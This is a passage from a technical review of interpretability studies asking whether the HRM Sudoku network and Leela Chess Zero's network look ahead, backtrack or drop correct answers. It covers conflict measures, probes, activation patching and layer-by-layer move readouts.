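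This is better evidence of commitment than Huginn's changing probabilities, because the researchers changed the state and found that states near one candidate took longer to reach the other. They show the map for one puzzle and report that the pattern is common among puzzles that HRM solves late.

To explain why the network gets stuck, Ren and Liu counted conflicts. For a grid $\hat{y}$, their measure adds up the repeated digits in every row, column and box $u$:

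$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1\big).$$

A legal grid scores 0. A false solution can have a low score that every small step would raise. One example involves the four squares where two rows cross two columns. The two columns run through the same boxes, and the two rows are in different boxes. The 5 in the upper left of these squares is a printed clue, and every square outside the four is correct.

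| | Solution | Stuck grid | One square corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 5 6 | 5 6 | 5 6 |
| Lower row | 6 5 | 5 6 | 6 6 |
| Conflicts | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The stuck grid has 2 conflicts, a repeated digit in each column. Correcting only the lower left square removes one of them but creates new ones in the row and the box, for a total of 3. Correcting only the lower right square also gives 3. Hill climbing that changes one square at a time would stay stuck there, because it accepts only improvements. HRM updates all squares together, so it could correct both at once and go straight from 2 conflicts to 0. A sudden solution therefore doesn't require the network to have explored an alternative in the meantime.

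In the puzzle Ren and Liu mapped, the false solution was a shallow low point of this measure, with a slight rise between it and the true solution. They write that it would be premature to say HRM minimises conflicts.

The important test for backtracking is whether the conflicts in a false solution make HRM leave it. A conflict alone isn't enough, because HRM often stays at a false solution until the end of its run. When it does leave, the cause is unclear. HRM's updates are deterministic, so if a segment didn't change its state at all, the state would never change again. If HRM leaves after ten segments, its state must therefore have been changing slightly all along. That change could come from accumulating evidence about the conflict or from unrelated drift.

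Rodrigues and Kang used probes on HRM's hidden state to predict whether a square's row, column or box broke the rules, with about 88% accuracy. They then removed the direction each probe used, which should make the answers worse if HRM relies on it to find errors. The effect was small and no worse than that of removing random directions. So HRM's state contains information about conflicts, but this experiment gives no evidence that the network uses it in the form the probes read.

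HRM may still store the same information in several directions, or in a form that a linear probe can't find. Rodrigues and Kang also looked for important features with sparse autoencoders. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. They conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state. This makes it hard to run the failure test that worked on the Sokoban agent.

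Ren and Liu call what HRM does guessing, because it settles on the first stable grid it reaches. They tested this by giving the network more attempts. They ran HRM on nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, which doesn't change the puzzle's logic, and took a majority vote among the runs that had stopped by themselves. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using ten copies of the network from different points in training gave 64.2%, and combining all their methods gave 96.9%.

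Simple elimination would solve exactly the same puzzles however the digits were labelled, so HRM doesn't carry out exact elimination. The gain could still come from search. A depth-first search that tries 1 before 2 reaches the solution sooner under some labellings than others, so with a limited number of steps it would solve some versions of a puzzle and not others. A network that has learned slightly different rules for each digit would also show the gain.

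### Correct answers that don't last

HRM sometimes abandons correct solutions too. Ren and Liu gave it puzzles with only one row or one square left to fill, and its answer stayed stable on only about 75% of them. Sometimes it found the right grid in the first two segments and then changed it to a wrong one. In rarer cases it never got the grid right, even though only one digit was missing. HRM can also overwrite the clues, because no fixed rule copies them into its answer.

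Changing a correct grid isn't backtracking, since the grid contains no conflict to trigger a revision. It resembles the overthinking described earlier, but its cause is clearer. HRM was trained only on extremely hard puzzles and rarely had to continue from an almost finished grid. On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept a solution once it had found it. When Ren and Liu added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the answers filled in, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9%.

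On mazes, they found the same instability in most failed cases. Some of these failures could look like backtracking to someone who recorded only that HRM switched routes, but the network had moved away from a correct answer without detecting an error in it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search plays out possible lines of moves and returns to the most promising ones, so the engine as a whole searches in the narrow sense. Researchers wanted to know whether the network also looks ahead by itself. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, treats each of the 64 squares like a token and gives a probability for every legal move in a position.

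Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. Each has one winning line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes further moves. They made a slightly altered version of each position, such as one with a piece removed. Then they ran the network on both versions and copied the hidden state of one square from the altered run into the original run.

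In layer 10, copying the state of the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the change or the first move, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that passes information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first. Blocking this connection, by setting one number to zero, lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, more than blocking all the head's other connections together. Other heads attend from a square to the squares a particular piece could reach from it, and the researchers think the network uses them to work out the consequences of later moves. A probe predicted the player's second move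 with 92% accuracy.

This state comes close to a partial plan. It predicts later moves and affects the first one, although nobody wrote a different line of play into it to test whether Leela would play that line. The evidence also comes only from positions where the network finds the right line, so it doesn't show what happens to lines that fail.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh in the line, counting both players' moves, though they weakened with distance. He also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about half the probability to each of two good moves. Disturbing the square where a later move in one line lands often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that the network had worked out both lines.

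The probabilities of the two moves compete in the output, so weakening one move raises the other's probability even if the two lines don't affect each other inside the network. In some of these positions, the head in layer 12 passed information back along each line separately. The two lines seem to develop in parallel and compete only in the output, rather than one suppressing the other. Cruz writes that he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

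### Good moves that later layers drop

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a preferred move from Leela's network after every layer. They used a version of the logit lens that sets the contributions of all later layers to zero. Unlike Huginn, Leela never trained to give an answer at these points, so they had to check that the readouts meant something. In a tournament between the readouts, playing strength generally rose with depth, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 for the full network. (Elo is the standard chess rating, and a higher number means a stronger player.)

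The intermediate moves are therefore meaningful, but most are the kind a weak player would make. Through the middle layers, the network's ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking. The probabilities are about as concentrated in early layers as in late ones, so the network reorders the moves instead of gradually putting more probability on one.

In one puzzle, the readout before the first layer favoured queen moves. Early layers favoured captures, layer 9 a check and layer 12 a quiet rook move, and the full network chose the right move, a knight sacrifice. The researchers interpret the sequence as chess heuristics of increasing complexity, which fits an estimate that improves as information arrives. The sequence may also look like a player trying four ideas and rejecting each one, but a readout of the leading move can't show whether any of these moves suppressed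 the others or was dropped because the network found a refutation.

The network also drops correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where some intermediate layer ranked the right first move highest but the full network chose another. In 87.3% of them, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaced the right move with a quiet one, which is neither a check nor a capture. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

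The look-ahead mechanism still worked on these puzzles. Disturbing the landing square of the later move again had a large effect, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so the last small network, which processes each square separately, must have replaced it.

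Here the network abandons a winning line, so the change of answer wasn't caused by that line failing. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. When the researchers applied it to the position after each move, it rated the correct move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The change therefore fails the test of causation and doesn't count as backtracking.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. They tested this by shifting the hidden state after layer 13 so that the network cared less about the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had failed before, but it failed 129 that it had solved.

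On that general set, however, the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. The change therefore did more than bring back moves that the network had found and dropped. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. The larger gain on forgotten puzzles still supports the researchers' explanation.

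They also checked whether the network was just reproducing its training targets. Leela's network is trained to match the moves that its tree search visits most. When they ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The search can return to a move that the network underrates, and with enough search the full engine solved forgotten puzzles. It needed more search with the final layer's probabilities than with the previous layer's.
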